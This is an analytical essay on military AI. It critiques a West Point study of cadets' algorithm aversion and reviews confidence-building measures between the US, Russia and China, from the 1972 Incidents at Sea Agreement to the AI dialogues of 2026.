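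The same arithmetic suggests that the aversion figures overstate how often people rejected good advice. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, then 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets failed to "follow" it 89% of the time. For the public the figure is 90%. Many participants had probably already given the right answer, and the analysis counted them as averse because they did not switch when the AI agreed with them.

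This is an inference. Kahn and colleagues say the bias measure covers only advice that contradicted the first answer, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. They admit that their aversion measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but they do not discuss cases where the advice matched the first answer. Neither the tables nor the supplement shows how often this happened. The overall switching rates do not help to test the inference, because the paper gives 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets in its tables but 11.6% and 6.5% in its text.

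If the inference is right, the cadets may have been better at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the young public got 52%. If each group's first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as its practice answers, the cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with correct advice. They switched in 29, or half. The public would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 and switched in 78, or a fifth. Time pressure probably made the cadets less accurate than they were in practice, which would narrow this gap. Recounting only the trials where the AI contradicted the first answer would show whether the conclusion about aversion still holds.

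### Did training make the difference?

The study did not test whether training works, because it had no group of untrained cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and exposure to AI explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nonetheless presents the result as proof that training works.

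Their own model gives little support to that explanation. It controls for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in AI, but only being at West Point clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. (The model has no squared term for background, so it could miss a curved relationship like the one from 2022.) Military training may explain the West Point result, but so may the academy's selection of students or a difference in effort. The young public scored barely above chance in practice rounds with no time limit, which suggests that many of them were not trying very hard.

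The two groups also answered three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much, and that the cadets' training is the difference that matters most. The first point is true of recognizing planes but not of trusting an AI's opinion about them. The second is hard to reconcile with their remark that some of the cadets' higher AI scores "undoubtedly" reflect wider use since 2022. The third is circular, because the effect of training is what the comparison is supposed to show. The groups differ in nationality too, since the cadets attend an American academy and the public sample comes from nine countries. A new survey of American students would address both the time gap and the difference in nationality.

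The study also tested cadets rather than officers. Kahn and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that West Point supplies many of the Army's future leaders, and they want to repeat the study with sergeants, older officers and other services. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The result is therefore encouraging about what an army could achieve, but less so about how its soldiers use AI today.

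The paper acknowledges that the task also leaves out errors of omission, because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. An officer who relies on an early-warning system could do very well in this experiment and still miss an attack when the system fails to give a warning.

### Evidence from a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, a larger military study that appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

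According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the experiments compared AI with human analysts. That comparison tests aversion better than counting people who keep their first answer, and the West Point study allows a rough version of it. The cadets switched their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, so they showed no special distrust of AI. The Israelis did, perhaps because approving a strike that could kill civilians is much more serious than labelling a plane on a screen.

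Another reader wondered how this aversion fits with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. People may be more careful when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short checks were probably wrong, and that the larger problem was that commanders required too little confidence before treating a target as valid. If so, the excessive reliance came from the rules of engagement, and making operators more sceptical would not have been enough to fix it.

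## Confidence-building measures for military AI and the US-China record

An army can reduce errors involving military AI on its own by retraining its operators and tightening its rules of engagement, but it cannot control how a rival government interprets the errors that remain. Kahn's diplomatic proposals mostly address this second problem, and they borrow heavily from the Cold War.

### How confidence-building measures differ from arms control

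Confidence-building measures became popular during the Cold War, when the great powers used them to lower the risk of a nuclear war that nobody wanted. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) mentions the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, neither of which removed any weapons. Under the Helsinki Final Act, states announced large military manoeuvres in advance so that a neighbour would not mistake an exercise for an invasion.

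Arms control removes or forbids weapons, so each side gives something up and wants proof that the other has done the same. A unilateral policy, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, places no obligations on other countries, and the government that issued it can change it. It may reassure a rival who reads it, but it doesn't set up a way for the two governments to contact each other after an accident.

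### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often shadowed each other at close range, pretended to attack and sometimes collided. The agreement that the two governments signed in May 1972 left both navies free to go on following each other, but set rules for how to do it:

- Ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
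- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots had to take care near the other side's ships and planes. They could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects close to them.
- Captains had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.
- Each government had to give several days' notice of anything it planned at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft.

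When incidents still occurred, the two sides exchanged information through their naval attachés, and delegations met every year to review the incidents. This let naval officers deal with a collision before it became a dispute between governments.

John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The easing of tension in the 1970s may partly explain the decline, although the annual meetings continued after relations worsened again. The agreement set rules for how ships should behave but did not settle where they could go. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the American ships had any right to be in its territorial waters. Disagreement over where ships may go is also a large part of the American quarrel with China at sea.

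### From dialogue to a nuclear declaration

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) begin *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* by arguing that states cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until armies have fought with it. Talking to rivals is a safer way to find out than fighting them. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that Cold War confidence-building measures will probably fail unless governments adapt them to current conditions. Armies have since gained combat experience with AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but not in a war between nuclear powers, the case that worries Kahn most.

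Horowitz and Kahn (2021) addressed the idea to the incoming administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, published eight days before Biden became president. They argued that the United States could cooperate with other countries to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict and still pursue military leadership. Their references already include the 1972 agreement. Horowitz and Kahn disclose that the military funders of the attitude surveys also helped pay for this work.

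Later that year, in an article for The Washington Quarterly, they distinguished three ways AI could cause a conflict. A system could malfunction, leaders and operators could use a working system badly and make a crisis worse, or uncertainty about how algorithms behave could make it harder for states to signal their intentions. If a crewed patrol boat turns away from a confrontation, the other side can take that as restraint, but if the boat is autonomous, the other side may not know whether anybody chose to turn it away. Better testing would help with malfunctions but do little for this signaling problem, because the rival does not see the tests.

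In 2022, Kahn proposed a declaration in which the five major nuclear powers, including China, would promise to keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch and to avoid putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. She would have preferred a treaty but settled for a declaration because relations were too tense and strict rules written so early might turn out to be wrong.

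The promise about platforms is closer to arms control than she suggests. She exempts ballistic missiles, which also carry no crew, because people control every step up to the launch. The US Air Force had said that its B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, would have one whenever it carried nuclear weapons, so Washington would give up little by making the promise. Russia, however, was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone, and Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. While Poseidon was still a project, it was plausible to argue that nobody would lose an existing capability, but Moscow would now probably see the promise as a demand to give up a weapon.

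### The Reaper collision

On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighter jets intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. In Kahn's account, the jets harassed it for nearly half an hour and dumped fuel over its wings and sensors. One jet then clipped the drone's propeller, its operators had to crash it into the sea, and Russia gave both pilots medals.

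According to Shugart (2024) in *Uncrewed but Confident*, the Russian pilots' behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The 1972 agreement defines an aircraft as a "manned" craft, so its protections for aircraft do not cover drones.

Kahn used the collision to argue for an autonomous incidents agreement. Governments would agree in advance on basic rules of behaviour and on a procedure that lets both sides back out of a confrontation after an accident. She thought 2023 was a good time to start, because military AI had become useful enough to matter while its future uses were still open to influence. Governments could also build on existing work, such as the model rules for uncrewed aircraft that the International Civil Aviation Organization was drafting.

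The Reaper is an imperfect example because people controlled it throughout, and Russian pilots, not a software error, caused the crash. The case is a good argument for extending the old rules to uncrewed craft, which might take little more than a new definition. It is less relevant to an autonomous system that attacks by mistake. An agreement covering such attacks would have to specify who contacts whom, how quickly, and what evidence the drone's owner hands over.

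It is also unclear whether removing the crew makes incidents more dangerous. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But pilots may take more risks around a drone when they know that nobody will die, especially if they are rewarded with medals. An agreement would be most useful if such encounters become common, since even a small chance of escalation in each one adds up.

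Few people had worked on the details. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a guess by a participant in the resulting workshop that people spent more hours that day thinking about confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than anyone had before.

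### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, committing itself to 12 principles. A revised version had 10. Thirty-one countries had endorsed the declaration by November 2023, and 49 had by January 2024, including Singapore and Malawi but not China or Russia.

Kahn called it the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI. She liked that it covers every military use of AI, whereas the long-running UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories promise, among other things, that their systems will have well-defined functions and methods that others can audit. The revision added a mention of automation bias but dropped a provision on decisions about nuclear weapons. She suggested that the nuclear powers make a separate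 commitment, which she thought "could be an easy win".

The Declaration could make accidents rarer if its signatories keep their promises. It does much less to build confidence between rivals, because the most important rivals of the United States have not signed it. Kahn saw it as a first step that needed follow-up meetings and a way to measure progress. She also thought the United States had lost time by publishing good policies without pressing other states to adopt similar ones.

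That follow-up depended on American interest, which seems to have faded. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on the private sector and "largely sidestepped" norms for military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025). Sidestepping these norms does not amount to withdrawing from the Declaration, but it is unclear how much influence the Declaration still has in Washington.

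Kahn's proposals are mostly multilateral. The nuclear declaration needs China and four other states to sign, while the autonomous incidents agreement is for states in general, even though the agreement it is modeled on had only two parties. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) addressed the two countries more directly, urging them to stop relying on unilateral statements and develop shared measures. The commentary was published soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

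### What the United States and China have agreed

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to what Kahn had asked for in 2022, but there is no evidence that her article influenced it. As she had pointed out, the principle was already in the US Nuclear Posture Review.

The statement is also narrower than her proposal. It came from only two of the five nuclear powers and left out uncrewed platforms. Kahn also wanted human involvement in early warning, where Petrov caught the false alarm of 1983. Under the Lima wording, a president could make the final decision based entirely on an AI system's mistaken warning.

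Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In a commentary, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the visit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Four months later, Xi went to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

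The two governments used different terms for AI. The White House said that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout.

China's Foreign Ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

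These steps provide two things the 1972 agreement had, a line of contact and regular meetings, but the published accounts mention no rules of conduct. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, officials could call each other, but they would have no agreed standard for what the drone should have done or what its owner now owed. They might also have to work out during the crisis whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

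Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that principle applies to AI in general.

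Bessent's two phrases would also have different effects. If a human must take part in every military decision, neither country could use an autonomous weapon, and the United States would have to change its own policy, which calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the rule applies only to major actions, it forbids almost nothing, because even an attack by a thousand autonomous drones would be allowed if a person ordered it. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until one does, it is safer to treat the understanding as a sign of shared concern than as a rule.

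Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. If the dialogue takes place, it would be a natural setting for Kahn's nuclear proposal, and Poseidon would probably be the hardest part.

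### Are the promises too cheap?

Kahn presents it as an advantage that a pledge not to let machines launch nuclear weapons requires nobody to give anything up. This invites the objection that the pledge seems to change nothing if no leader would let a machine launch them anyway.

Kahn replies that states can agree on a norm more easily before any of them has a capability to lose. As AI gets better at early warning, some general will eventually propose automating more of the response, and officials who disagree will be able to cite a public commitment. China's behaviour also suggests that the promise was at least a small concession. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. China took six months to do so, and Russia did not join the Lima statement.

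Still, the objection is right about the pledge's immediate effect. A promise about who decides also does nothing to reduce automation bias, which is the more likely danger.

### Can anyone check?

Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires human approval, and even if they could read the code, its owner could change it after they left. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that verification is hard for any military software but argues that several methods could make it possible. It also argues that states could ban some uses of AI if they defined them clearly enough.

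Verification is a much bigger problem for some of Kahn's proposals than for others. A rival would find it nearly impossible to observe whether humans control a launch. An incidents agreement is easier to verify because it mostly regulates behaviour in the open, where a ship's crew can see and film a drone that comes too close. The 1972 agreement needed no inspections for the same reason. But even if an agreement required a government to explain an accident, the government might have to prove that its drone had malfunctioned, and the other side could suspect it of editing the records.

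### China and military contacts

The most serious objection to confidence-building measures is that earlier agreements between China and the United States did not prevent dangerous encounters. The two countries have had an agreement on military maritime consultation since 1998, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. In 2014 the two countries added rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters continued.

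Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. During the balloon crisis, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military channels are therefore likely to be closed in a crisis, when they are most needed.

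At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace, and advised other countries to "mind your own business". In the Chinese view, safety rules mainly make it less risky for the United States to patrol near China. The Soviet Union gained more from mutual protection because its own large navy sailed the world's oceans.

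Kahn's history is a little too favourable here. She writes that Cold War measures worked because they reinforced one another, but she includes Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which the Soviet Union rejected. Her point that measures work cumulatively partly answers this objection, since a failed measure can prepare the way for a later one, and an Open Skies treaty was signed in 1992. China's incentives may also be changing. As its navy and drones operate further from home, it has more to lose from an accident. That could explain why it agreed to two new channels in 2026, but a simpler explanation is that relations were good that year. The next dispute over Taiwan will test these explanations better than any summit.

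### Would a ban be better?

Some critics want binding law instead. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* calls for an international convention to restrict or prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but concedes that China and Russia are unlikely to join. At the UN talks in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using such weapons, but its definition covered only systems that could not be stopped once started and that learned to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so the ban would not affect most real autonomous weapons.

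A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover the decision-support systems that armies already use to find targets. Its supporters are still right to worry about civilians whom a weapon misidentifies as soldiers in a war that both sides meant to fight. Kahn's proposals do not address this problem, because confidence-building measures protect states from wars they did not intend.

The two approaches are compatible, and Kahn thinks the UN talks on autonomous weapons reinforce the Declaration. But a treaty that binds both powers is very unlikely, and Washington is an obstacle as well as Beijing. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
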